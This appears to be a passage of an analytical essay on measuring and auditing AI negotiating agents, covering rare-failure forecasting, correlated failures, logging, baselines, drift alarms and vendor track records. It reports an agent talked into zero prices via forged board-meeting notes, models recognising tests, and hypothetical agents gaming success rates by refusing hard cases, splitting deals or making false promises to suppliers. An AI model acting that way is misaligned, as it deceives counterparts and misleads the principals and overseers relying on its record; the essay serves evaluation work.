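An agent might keep its principal's limit secret in two test negotiations, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in the first and a one-in-a-million chance in the second. Recording both as passes discards this difference. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast failures too rare to appear in the test.

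For each prompt, they measure the *elicitation probability*, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They can do this by sampling many answers or, more cheaply, by reading off the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. They then take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities and convert each probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

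The highest of 1,000 probabilities is a rough estimate for the riskiest prompt in 1,000, the second highest for the riskiest in 500, and so on. The researchers plot the ten scores against the logarithms of 1,000, 500 and so on, fit a straight line and extend it to the riskiest prompt in 10,000 or 100,000. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of very large and very small observations, allows three shapes for the far end of a distribution, and the method assumes the one that makes this line straight.

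On such a line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose a tester applies this to negotiation scenarios and finds these chances that the agent reveals its limit:

| Number of scenarios | Chance of a leak in the riskiest one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Measured |
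| 10,000 | 1 in 178 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 49 | Forecast |

The base-10 logarithm goes from −4 to −3, so the factor is 0.75. The next two values are −2.25 and about −1.69.

A principal cares about the chance of any leak, which is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

In this example, the chance of at least one leak is about 4.5% across the 100 riskiest of 10,000 scenarios, but only 0.6% in the riskiest one.

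Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so some misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

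The method assumes that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same source, and that nobody adapts their approach after seeing how the model responds, but suppliers who negotiate for a living will adapt. Using only ten prompts also makes the line sensitive to which ones are in the test. And if the agent leaks its limit only when a seller claims to be its principal's accountant, a sample without such sellers may not reveal the danger.

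Rare failures are harder to measure in whole negotiations than in single answers, because estimating a 1-in-10,000 chance of failure by repetition takes tens of thousands of runs of the same scenario. Testers can instead save a conversation just before a dangerous moment, such as a direct question about the budget, and measure only the next reply, which takes less computation. This gives the chance of a leak at that point, so they also have to estimate how often real negotiations get there.

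### Why copies fail together

All these estimates treat the outcomes of different negotiations as independent. That is partly reasonable for a team of human buyers, who have different weaknesses and can warn each other about a dishonest supplier. But 10,000 copies of one configuration have the same weaknesses, so a false claim about a rival offer that works on one copy will probably work on many others. The supplier who discovered it can use it every week or tell other suppliers.

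PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes a small real case in which Anthropic set up an AI agent to run a shop in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Nearly 70 journalists dealt with the agent over Slack. They twice talked it into cutting every price to zero, first by persuading it to embrace its "communist roots" and later by showing it forged notes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended the authority of the AI supervising it. The agent also approved buying a games console, wine and a live fish, all of which it gave away, and the shop ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

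The journalists were looking for weaknesses, so the case can't be used to estimate how often ordinary customers would manage the same thing. It does show how failures cluster, since each time one successful argument changed the price of everything in the shop. A different argument worked the second time, so a fix aimed only at the first would not have been enough.

### The same average with a different worst year

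Suppose two firms each conduct 10,000 negotiations a year, and every failure costs $500. At the first firm, each negotiation has an independent 0.1% chance of failing. The second firm's agent has a flaw that a supplier discovers in one year out of a hundred. When that happens, 1,000 of the year's negotiations fail, and in other years none do. Both firms average ten failures a year:

| Yearly result | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
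|---|---|---|
| Average loss | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Standard deviation | $1,580 | $49,750 |
| Chance of no failures | 0.005% | 99% |
| 95th percentile of losses | $7,500 | $0 |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of years | About $9,700 | $500,000 |

The firm with independent failures can budget for its losses almost like a running cost. The other firm will probably lose nothing for decades and may then lose $500,000 in a single year. Its agent looks safer at the 95th percentile of annual losses, because such a loss occurs in fewer than one year in twenty.

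For the shared flaw, the rule of three gives the wrong answer. After a year without failures, it gives an upper bound of 3/10,000, or 0.03%, on the failure rate, but the true long-run average is 0.1%. The year contained 10,000 negotiations but only one trial of whether a supplier would discover the flaw. Failures in any two negotiations have a correlation of about 0.1, so, by the design effect, the 10,000 negotiations provide only as much information as about ten independent ones.

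After finding a failure, testers can replay the counterpart's messages in other scenarios to see how often it recurs. A false claim that works in 90 of 100 attempts is much more useful to a supplier than one that works once, because any supplier who learns it can keep using it. The report should list the causes of failures as well as the total, because ten failures with the same cause are a different problem from ten unrelated ones.

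The firm can also limit the damage by stopping the agent after 50 failures, which would cut the loss in the worst year from $500,000 to $25,000 if the firm notices the failures quickly. It could also divide the work between two models with unrelated flaws. It would then face about a 2% chance each year of losing $250,000 instead of a 1% chance of losing $500,000. The average loss would stay the same, and dividing the work would help less if one trick worked on both models.

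A counterpart's arguments have no effect on a simple program that blocks any contract outside the principal's limits. But the agent must have no way to change those limits or switch the program off, because a counterpart could persuade the agent to do so. The program also can't stop the agent from revealing a secret or making a false promise in conversation, so the firm still needs to test the agent against counterparts who try to cause those failures.

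## Keeping a track record in real use

Once a firm starts using its agent, every purchase adds a result to the agent's *track record*. These results come from the firm's own goods and suppliers, which no simulator matches exactly.

### What to log

As in a test, the firm should number each negotiation before it starts. Each entry then needs:

- the supplier, the goods, the date and the language
- the principal's limit, instructions and best alternative at that moment
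- who or what sent the case to the agent
- the exact configuration
- every message and offer, including refused offers
- how the negotiation ended (a deal, an impasse, silence or a handover to an employee), who ended it and why
- the final terms, or what the firm paid elsewhere if there was no deal
- model fees and employees' time
- later events, such as short deliveries, returns and disputes

If the agent refuses to pay $85 for a desk and the firm then buys one from a shop for $100, the failed negotiation cost the firm $15. When the agent hands a negotiation over to an employee, its record should also include the handover, the price the employee got and the time it took.

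In *E-Commerce Bench*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) had 18 language models run simulated online shops for a year. The models never returned to 10.9% of the negotiations they opened, and the study's bargaining scores leave these out. In one completed deal, GPT-5.5 ordered 150 packs of ibuprofen at ¥112 each, but only 103 arrived. The arrival notice didn't mention the shortfall, and the model never compared the delivery with its order. It paid about ¥163 for each pack it received, but a log that stopped at the agreement would have shown a price of ¥112.

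A provider can change a model without changing its name, so each entry has to identify the exact configuration. The firm should record the model's dated version and keep a copy of the instructions, tools and settings. If the provider offers no fixed versions, the firm can run the same few dozen test scenarios every week to look for changes. Settings can greatly affect results. In Fan and colleagues' study, GLM 5.2 finished the year with an average of ¥301,000 at a high reasoning setting and ¥115,000 at the maximum setting. Each setting had only five runs, but the gap is almost three standard errors.

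### What to compare the price with

The firm doesn't know the seller's limit, so it can't calculate a surplus share and has to compare the price with something else. Here are four stand-ins for a desk that the agent bought for $75:

| Stand-in | Figure | Apparent saving | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price | $95 | 21% | Too high, because the seller sets it |
| Last contract | $70 | −7% | Too low if market prices have risen, too high if they have fallen |
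| A rival's first bid | $82 | 9% | Too high, because the rival would probably have gone lower |
| Human buyers' average on similar desks | $77 | 3% | Too high if the agent gets easier cases, too low if it gets harder ones |

The price in the last contract is easy to find but goes out of date. If desk prices have risen 10% since the firm paid $70, the equivalent price today is $77, so an agent that pays $75 has saved $2. A firm that sends the agent its most overpriced contracts will also see savings that almost any renegotiation would have produced.

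Rival bids are useful because they are real alternatives, but they can make the saving look too small, for instance if the rival's desk is cheaper because it is worse.

A log provides some evidence of a seller's limit. A seller who once accepted $68 had a limit of $68 or less that day. A refusal of $62 is much weaker evidence, since the seller may have been bluffing. In E-Commerce Bench, a supplier's limit for an item stays fixed, so each new lowest accepted price narrows the range of possible limits. Real suppliers' costs change, so old prices gradually become less useful as evidence.

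### Who gets the easy cases

Firms rarely choose at random which purchases to automate. Pactum (2026) announced a program that checks purchase requests for worthwhile negotiation opportunities before passing them to its negotiating agents, though buyers can still negotiate themselves. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* reports that the shipping company Maersk set its buyers yearly targets for automated auctions, and buyers and business-unit heads chose the deals that suited them best. Both practices make commercial sense, but they mean the automated deals aren't comparable to the rest.

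A firm can solve this by assigning cases by lottery. Suppose it randomly sends 80% of its cases to the new agent, 10% to the previous version and 10% to human buyers. Each group then has about the same mix of easy and difficult sellers, even in ways that nobody recorded. The firm doesn't need to know the sellers' limits to compare the groups. If purchases have the same average value in two groups and one group pays an average of $2 less per desk, that group gains $2 more per desk. The average price has to include cases that ended in an impasse, counted at whatever the firm paid elsewhere. Project Deal assigned its models by lottery for the same reason.

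Some purchases may be too important to assign by lottery. Buyers can exclude these beforehand and log them, and the comparison then covers only the remaining purchases. If suppliers deal with the firm repeatedly, the lottery should assign suppliers instead of individual purchases, so that no supplier meets all three.

After the lottery, every case has to stay in its original group. Suppose the agent gets 1,000 cases, closes 850 with an average saving of 4%, and hands the 150 hardest to employees, who save 1%. Human buyers with their own 1,000 cases save 3.7%. The agent seems better if the firm counts only the deals it closed, but its group as a whole saved

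(850 × 4% + 150 × 1%) / 1,000 = 3.55%

The human group can be small, but its size limits the precision of the comparison. If savings have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, comparing 8,000 agent cases with 1,000 human ones gives a 95% margin of error of ±0.53 points. With unlimited agent cases, the margin would still be ±0.50 points.

The previous version is a useful control when the market moves. If desk prices fall 3%, both versions will appear to save more, but the difference between them should stay about the same.

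### Walmart's published savings

Most published results from real supplier negotiations have no such comparison group. Walmart's use of Pactum's software is the best-known case. PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot* cites a company release in which the software closed deals with 68% of suppliers and saved Walmart 3% on average. Fox Business also attributes the 3% figure to Pactum. If that figure covers only the suppliers who agreed, the average saving across all suppliers approached is about 2%.

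MIT Sloan Management Review reports much higher average savings for Walmart's chatbot, of 7% to 10%. The difference may be due to the suppliers, since Walmart had expanded the program to larger ones and to more countries. It may also be due to the baseline, which the article doesn't state. The article does give a baseline for Maersk, which saved 7% to 8% compared with manual negotiations, but that figure covers several kinds of automated negotiation, and the article doesn't explain how the automated and manual cases were matched.

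Some of the gains are later payment dates. Pactum says its software got Walmart an average of 35 more days to pay, and that 68% of suppliers agreed. At an interest rate of 5% a year, paying 35 days later is worth about 0.5% of the price. Pactum's *Capture savings* reports a median gain of 30 days "where suppliers improved their terms", so that median excludes every supplier that refused.

Discounts for early payment can also count as savings. In Pactum's case study *a Fortune 50 retailer achieves 1.5% savings through early payment discounts*, suppliers offered an average discount of 1.5%. At the same interest rate, having to pay 30 days sooner would reduce the retailer's benefit to about 1.1%.

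The survey figures differ between sources. According to the company release, 83% of suppliers found the chatbot easy to use. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that 67% found it easy to use and 83% liked being able to make counteroffers. The figures may come from two surveys, or someone may have attached the 83% to the wrong question.

Vendors also have a financial interest in how people count results. Fortune (2021) reported that Pactum charged $600 to $6,500 for each successful negotiation, so it earned more by closing more deals. MIT Sloan Management Review describes another provider that takes its fee from the savings, so a higher baseline would increase its income.

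More recent publications haven't settled the question. Pactum's *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous* lists more than 2,500 negotiations at Honeywell and typical cost reductions of 1% to 7%, again without a baseline. In June 2026, Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* still cited Pactum's website as its source on Walmart's use of the software. There doesn't seem to be a published trial that randomly assigned suppliers to the software or to human buyers.

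The results may still be good for Walmart. According to an interview about Pactum in Procurement Magazine (2026), companies don't negotiate with most of their suppliers at all, so even 2% is better than nothing. But the results don't show that the software bargains as well as a person. They are also weak evidence about agents that run on a language model, because MIT Sloan Management Review describes these tools as deterministic, meaning they rule out surprise results.

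### Noticing when failures double

Suppose an agent handles 200 purchases a week, and the share in which it breaches its instructions rises from 1% to 2%. The firm now sees about four breaches a week instead of two. But even at the old rate, about one week in seven would have at least four breaches, so a single week like that is weak evidence that the rate has risen.

The firm could raise an alarm after any week with five or more failures. If the failure rate stays at its old level, the chance of such a week is 5%, the usual threshold for a statistical test. But the firm runs the test 52 times a year, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 94%. Testing the whole record so far each week also produces too many false alarms. Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 that an ordinary 5% test on a growing record has a 19% chance of a false alarm within ten checks and a 32%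 chance within 50.

A test that allows unlimited checks can start from a ratio:

probability of the record at a 2% failure rate / probability of the record at a 1% failure rate

The ratio starts at 1. Every failure doubles it (0.02/0.01), and every negotiation without a failure multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the firm checks it.

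A *confidence sequence* extends this idea to a range. It is a series of intervals, one for each moment, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. This makes them wider than ordinary confidence intervals. After 100 failures in 10,000 negotiations, an ordinary interval runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%, while one common type of confidence sequence gives about 0.6% to 1.5%.

Confidence sequences work well for estimating a rate that stays the same, but a long good record makes a recent change hard to see. After 10,000 negotiations at a rate of 1%, the ratio above is so small that nearly 9,000 more at 2% would be needed to raise the ratio to 20.

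The *cumulative-sum chart*, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, avoids this by not letting good results build up. The firm keeps a score that starts at zero. Each failure adds 68 points and each negotiation without a failure subtracts one, but the score never goes below zero. (The points are roughly proportional to the logarithms of the two multipliers, which are 0.693 and −0.0102.) The firm investigates when the score reaches 400. Starting from zero, six failures in a row would be enough.

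| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms at 1% | Average time to notice a rise to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Five or more failures in a week | 19 weeks | 2.7 weeks |
| Six or more failures in a week | 62 weeks | 4.7 weeks |
| Seven or more failures in a week | 234 weeks | 9.2 weeks |
| Cumulative sum reaches 400 | 108 weeks | 4.3 weeks |

The cumulative sum detects the change slightly sooner than the six-failure rule and has far fewer false alarms. Detection takes about 850 negotiations on average, which include 17 failures at the new rate. A lower threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms.

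These figures assume that failures are independent and that the firm learns of each one immediately. If the firm learns of breaches a month late, the alarm will also be a month late. An alarm also doesn't identify the cause, which could be a changed model, harder purchases or one supplier who has found a weakness. If the previous version's failure rate rises at the same time, the new model probably isn't the cause.

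### Buying from the same supplier again

An unchanged agent can start getting worse prices because suppliers learn its habits. Suppose the desk buyer's agent always agrees to $78 if the talks last long enough. A supplier who has sold to it ten times may notice and wait. If the average price rises from $75 to $78, the firm pays $30,000 more over 10,000 purchases. Pungas's *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’* describes how agents in the MIT competition often gave away their limits to opponents who probed for them.

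The firm can look for this by comparing new and returning suppliers in the same month, when both face the same market prices. It should also follow the same suppliers over time, because those who got the best prices may be the most likely to return.

Repeated dealings can help the buyer too. Revilla and Saenz report that Maersk's system got better prices after more rounds with a particular supplier, but they don't compare this with what would have happened otherwise.

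E-Commerce Bench, published in August 2026, measures whether agents keep a good price. Each model starts with ¥100,000 and runs up to four shops for 365 simulated days, buying from 576 suppliers, 152 of them fraudulent. As in TERMS-Bench, a program makes the suppliers' decisions and a language model only puts them into words. The 18 models ran five simulated years each and made 8,647 repeat purchases of an item from the same honest supplier.

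For every repeat purchase, Fan and colleagues calculate how far the price exceeds the best one the agent had already obtained from that supplier for that item. They average these overpayments, then shuffle each item's prices into random orders 400 times and average the overpayments again. The measure is

actual average overpayment / average overpayment after shuffling

Suppose an agent buys the same desk for $70, then $74, then $78. Compared with the lowest price it has already paid, it overpays by $4 and then $8, an average of $6. The average across all six possible orders of these prices is $3.33, so the ratio is 1.8. If the prices had come in the opposite order, the agent would never have overpaid and the ratio would be zero.

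Of the 18 models, only Qwen3.8-Max-Preview (0.83) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.92) scored below 1, though Gemini's result could easily be chance. The median was 1.37, and 15 models did significantly worse than random order. Sixteen models secured less of the surplus in the second half of the year than in the first.

Scoring each negotiation separately would have hidden this. All the models closed at least 96% of the negotiations they finished with honest suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 got the best prices per deal, securing 81% of the range between the supplier's limit and the resale price, but it scored 1.42 on repeat purchases. But the ratio doesn't show how much money is at stake. GLM 5.2 at its maximum setting overpaid by 11.7% of the bargaining range on average, compared with 8.4% after shuffling. On a desk with $40 of surplus, that would be $4.68 instead of $3.36.

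Forgetting may explain part of the problem. The software deletes the oldest messages once a conversation passes 120,000 tokens. The models could save up to 20 notes, but only 2.1% of their actions involved notes. Fan and colleagues can't tell whether forgetting or poor reasoning was the main cause. A firm could give its agent the best past price at the start of each negotiation. That would at least rule out forgetting.

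The models also bought again from suppliers who had cheated them. Of their 1,141 deals with fraudulent suppliers, 943 were for an item they bought from that supplier at least twice. In one case, GPT-5.5 reordered smartphones because customers had returned none, but it had sold only four and returns took several days to arrive. Ten days later, customers were returning half the phones sold from that batch.

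The simulated suppliers restart their bargaining strategy with every order, so the study can't show what happens when a supplier learns the agent's habits. Their opening price also changes between orders, and the records don't include it, so higher opening prices may explain some of the higher final prices. The Qwen team at Alibaba led the study, and its own model came first on this measure.

### What an update does to the record

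A new model can bargain quite differently from the previous one, even when both come from the same company. These are three successive versions of Claude Opus in E-Commerce Bench:

| Version | Share of the bargaining range | Spending that went to fraudulent suppliers | Final assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 0.65 | 15.0% | ¥258,000 |
| 4.7 | 0.81 | 0.1% | ¥259,000 |
| 4.8 | 0.66 | 5.4% | ¥498,000 |

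Version 4.8 of the model finished with nearly twice the assets of version 4.7, but it bargained less well. The fraud figures are less certain because they varied a lot between runs.

The record of market prices, suppliers and human buyers' results remains useful after an update. The agent's own failure rate needs a discount, which the firm can base on how much earlier updates changed it. If p is the old rate, n the number of old negotiations and s the typical change after an update (as a standard deviation), the old record is worth about

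p(1 − p) / (s² + p(1 − p)/n)

negotiations with the new version. The bottom of the fraction adds two uncertainties, one about the change and one about the old rate itself.

Suppose the old version failed 100 times in 10,000 negotiations (1%), and the new one has failed 10 times in its first 500 (2%):

| Typical change after an update | What the old record is worth | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
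| None | 10,000 negotiations | 1.05% |
| 0.1 percentage points | About 5,000 | 1.09% |
| 0.5 percentage points | About 380 | 1.57% |
| 1 percentage point | About 100 | 1.84% |

If updates typically change the rate by half a percentage point, even a million old negotiations would be worth only about 400 new ones. A firm that has seen only two or three updates can't estimate the typical change well, so it should try several values.

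For rare and very costly failures, it is safer to give the old version's record no weight. An update can introduce a flaw that the old version never had, and 10,000 safe negotiations with the old version provide no evidence about that flaw. The firm can start the new version on a small share of cases, keep the old one running beside it, and increase the share as results come in.

### When a model recognises a test

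One reason to rely on real records is that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading language models could distinguish test transcripts from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people. An agent might keep to its limit more carefully in a test, or it might take more risks because no real money is involved. Either would make the test results misleading, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't help.

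In real use, the firm bears the consequences of every failure it discovers. A model can also mistake a real negotiation for a test, especially if the supplier's messages look odd. Needham and colleagues' result doesn't show that recognising a test changes how agents bargain.

A firm can check for this with its own log. It takes a random sample of real purchases and gives the same agent the same instructions and opening message in a simulator. It then compares the first offers, because later offers are also affected by differences between the real seller and the simulated one. If the agent opens at $62 on average in real use and $66 in the simulator, something about the test has changed its behaviour, though not necessarily the fact that it is a test. The firm can then make the simulated messages more realistic and see whether the gap closes.

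## Judging a track record that someone else reports

Suppose a vendor advertises "98% success in 50,000 negotiations" for its agent. If the count were complete and the negotiations independent, the 95% margin of error would be only ±0.12 percentage points. But the vendor keeps the log and decides what to count, and a customer, a supplier about to face the agent, or a regulator may see only the claim.

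### Five questions for the vendor

The outsider can ask five questions. The order matters, because each answer changes the figure to which the next question applies. The answers here are invented:

| Question | Answer | Revised figure |
|---|---|---|
| Which configuration? | Earlier versions conducted 44,000 of the negotiations. The current one succeeded in 5,760 of 6,000. | 96% |
| Which negotiations are missing? | Another 2,000 timed out or went to employees. | 5,760 of 8,000, or 72% |
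| Who chose and checked the measure? | The vendor counted every deal as a success. An outside auditor read 200 of the deals, and the agent had broken its instructions in 25. | About 63% |
| Against what baseline? | Human buyers made valid deals in 550 of 1,000 similar cases. | 8 points better than people |
| With what margin of error? | The 8,000 negotiations involved only 400 suppliers. | 3 to 13 points better |

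To answer the first question, the outsider needs separate results for each configuration. Identical copies can share a record, so it doesn't matter whether one copy or a thousand conducted the 6,000 negotiations.

To show that no failures were left out, the vendor has to report how many negotiations the agent started and how each one ended. If a claim of 49,000 successes in 50,000 negotiations omits m failures, the true success rate is 49,000/(50,000 + m). That is 89% if 5,000 are missing and 49% if 50,000 are missing. Without the vendor's full count, readers can't tell how low the rate might be.

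A correction can also raise the figure, for example by excluding negotiations where no deal was possible. If there were 1,600 of these among the 8,000, the agent made valid deals in 5,040 of the other 6,400, or 79%. The human buyers' rate would rise too if they faced as many.

The right measure depends on who is asking. A customer wants to know what principals gained, while a supplier may care more about how often the agent lies. A regulator might check whether some groups of principals did much worse than others. Whatever the measure, the vendor should have defined it in writing before seeing the results, and someone else should pick the deals to check.

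An agent's 63% success rate sounds poor to an outsider who doesn't know that human buyers achieved 55%. Comparing the two rates is fair only if cases were assigned at random to the agent or the human buyers.

The last row assumes 20 negotiations with each supplier and a correlation of 0.3 between results with the same supplier. The design effect is then 6.7, so the 8,000 negotiations give about as much information as 1,200 independent ones. The audit adds even more uncertainty because it covered only 200 deals. Combining these with the uncertainty in the human buyers' rate gives a margin of about ±5 points. Auditing 800 deals would narrow it to about ±4.

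### Ratings that leave out bad trades

Online marketplaces have published track records since the 1990s, and many look as good as the vendor's. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examined ratings of about 743,000 eBay users and found that 67% had a perfect record. It also cites an estimate by Chrysanthos Dellarocas and Charles Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21% of eBay transactions.

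Fear of retaliation explains part of the difference. Until 2007, eBay buyers and sellers rated each other and each rating appeared immediately, so a seller could see a complaint and respond with one of their own. Bolton and colleagues found this pattern in 700,000 transactions. When both sides left a bad or neutral rating or later withdrew one, the seller had rated second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers typically answered a negative rating with a negative one within a day, but took about three days to respond to a positive rating.

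Many unhappy eBay buyers left no rating, so Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis proposed in 2015 that a seller's score should be the number of positive ratings divided by all transactions, including unrated ones. Suppose two sellers each have 99 positive ratings and one negative, but the first made 110 sales and the second made 200. Both have 99% positive ratings, but the first scores 90% on Nosko and Tadelis's measure and the second scores 49.5%. When Nosko and Tadelis gave sellers with better scores more prominence in some eBay users' search results, those users were more likely to buy on eBay again.

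Marketplaces have tried to stop retaliatory ratings, but they may receive fewer ratings as a result. RentACoder, a site for hiring programmers, began hiding each rating until both sides had submitted theirs or the deadline had passed. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, but programmers received fewer ratings. eBay added detailed ratings that only buyers could give. On Amazon's German site, where in practice only buyers rate, they rated about 41% of transactions, roughly half the rate on eBay.

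In laboratory markets, letting traders take back a complaint led them to rate strategically and trust one another less (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2015, *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets*).

Software agents could also retaliate, even without anger, if they were instructed to protect their ratings. But a firm with a complete log can count overspending, impasses and late deliveries itself, without relying on volunteered ratings. It still needs to ask counterparts about things the log doesn't contain, such as whether a supplier later found out that the agent had misled them.

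### New names and copied agents

A trader with a bad record can also abandon it and register again. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models this with randomly paired players who either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators gain 1 each, and two cheats gain nothing. If one player cheats a cooperator, the cheat gains 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

If names are permanent, other players can punish a cheat at the next meeting, so everyone does best by cooperating. If players can change names freely, a cheat can pose as a newcomer every time and keep gaining 2. Established players can prevent this by treating newcomers badly until they build a good record, but this also hurts honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation than this one.

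An entry fee makes new names expensive but also keeps out honest people who would gain little from joining. Friedman and Resnick's other solution is a certificate that gives each person one permanent pseudonym per market. Other traders can see the pseudonym's whole record without learning who holds it.

Renaming is an even bigger problem with software, because a vendor can run many copies under different names and advertise the luckiest. Suppose 20 identical copies succeed 90% of the time and each conducts 100 negotiations. The best of them will typically have about 95 successes. Giving each copy a permanent pseudonym wouldn't prevent this, so the identifier has to belong to the company responsible for the agent, and the company has to list all its copies and configurations. Companies can change their names too, but setting up a new company costs more than starting another copy.

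Research on honesty applies less well to AI agents. Dellarocas found in a theoretical model that publishing a seller's detailed history makes a market no more efficient than publishing a simple summary of good and bad ratings. His model deals with *moral hazard*, in which sellers decide how well to treat buyers. An unchanged agent's record mainly measures how well it bargains, and a longer record narrows the margin of error. An update can also change an agent's behaviour overnight, which rarely happens with a person. A bad rating influences an agent's behaviour only if the developer or principal responds to it.

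### When the published figure becomes the target

Publishing a success rate gives the vendor a reason to raise it, even in ways that don't help the principal. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect strong demand for information about agents' performance, and justified concern about developers gaming the benchmarks (*The Coasean Singularity?*, 2025).

An agent can raise its published closing rate by refusing hard cases before they count as negotiations. Suppose it closes 99% of 9,000 easy cases and 50% of 1,000 hard ones, for an overall rate of 94%. If it refuses the hard cases at the start, its published rate rises to 99%, but its principals lose 500 deals. Walking away partway through a negotiation can also raise any score based only on completed deals. The outsider should therefore ask how many cases principals submitted, as well as how many negotiations the agent started.

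An agent can also raise its success rate by splitting its deals. Suppose it succeeds in 80 of 100 purchases and divides 20 of the successful ones into ten small contracts each. Its record now shows 260 successes in 280 negotiations, or 93%, though it bought the same goods. Counting all contracts with one supplier in the same week as one negotiation would remove most of this increase. Weighting contracts by the money involved would remove all of it, but would make the estimated success rate somewhat less precise.

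A vendor can build a record on easy work and use it to sell the agent for something harder. Cabral and Hortaçsu describe a version of this on eBay, where someone who planned to sell could first collect good ratings as a buyer. eBay's main score gave ratings from both roles equal weight, although buyers had far fewer opportunities to cheat. For an AI agent, 50,000 purchases of printer paper are weak evidence of how well it would negotiate an office lease.

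If the published figure is the average saving, the agent can raise it at its suppliers' expense, for example by making false promises about future orders. The savings appear immediately, while the suppliers' losses appear later or in someone else's accounts. Publishing the rate of false statements or supplier complaints would make such tactics harder to hide. But suppliers who fear losing business may stay silent, as eBay's buyers did.

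### Hidden tests, audits and signatures

An independent organisation can write its own scenarios, keep them secret and run every vendor's agent on them, so vendors can't choose the cases or prepare for them. Writing and replacing scenarios costs money, and a hidden test can still leak. For example, if the agent runs on the developer's servers, the developer receives every conversation. If an agent normally succeeds in 70% of scenarios but has learned to pass 100 leaked ones out of 500, its score rises to 76%. The tester can check for leaks by adding new scenarios each round and comparing the agent's results on the old and new ones.

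ANAC's organisers already run other people's agents on common scenarios, but they do so for a research competition, not to certify agents for buyers. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that people will also use their current agents to interview and test new ones. This could make private tests cheap, but an agent from the same developer as the candidate might share its weaknesses and miss them.

In an audit, the auditor picks real negotiations at random from the vendor's numbered list and checks the messages, instructions and final terms of each. If 300 random entries contain no errors, the error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. At 15 minutes per entry and $100 an hour, the audit costs $7,500.

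The vendor could have left failed negotiations off the list. The auditor can find missing deals by comparing the list with bank payments, but a failed negotiation leaves no payment, so the auditor also has to ask a sample of suppliers for their own copies of the messages. Much of the evidence that vendors publish is still self-reported, like Pactum's figures for Walmart.

A signed record makes later changes visible. For each entry, the vendor's software computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The entry can include hashes of the instructions, tools and settings, which tie it to one configuration. It can also include the previous entry's hash, which reveals whether someone has removed an entry from the middle. The vendor then adds a digital signature.

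The vendor could still record a false price, and having both parties sign the final terms helps prevent this. It could also keep two logs and show only the better one, and regularly giving the latest hash to an outsider helps prevent that. When another company hosts the model, the vendor can't compute the model's hash, so that company has to vouch for it. Some hardware can prove which program it ran. In a signed record, even correcting a typo creates a new configuration, so someone has to decide which records to combine.

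### The ERC-8004 registries

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a standard for public registries of AI agents on *blockchains*, which are shared public ledgers that many computers maintain so that no single company controls them. An identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a description, and a reputation registry stores ratings from clients. A validation registry is meant to hold independent checks of an agent's work, including hardware proofs of what the agent ran.

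The first two registries have been running on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026) reports that they had reached more than twenty networks by September. But the standard was still a draft, and its developers had withdrawn the validation registry for further work, so teams that need such checks have to arrange them with individual providers.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026:

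| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no link to a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers with signs of coordination | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
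| Typical cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registered agents were placeholders, and hardly any ratings included evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. Xiong and colleagues identified coordinated reviewers by tracing who first put money into their accounts. A shared funding source doesn't prove fraud, since one service might fund accounts for many genuine users, but the largest groups of reviewers also reused the same scores and labels across many agents.

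Fake ratings cost very little. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and the maximum is 100, raising its average to 90 takes

n × (90 − m) / (100 − 90)

extra ratings of 100, rounded up. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs four more, which would cost about one cent on Base. The median agent needed only one. The deployed registry doesn't even enforce a maximum of 100 or a minimum of zero. Its most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero.

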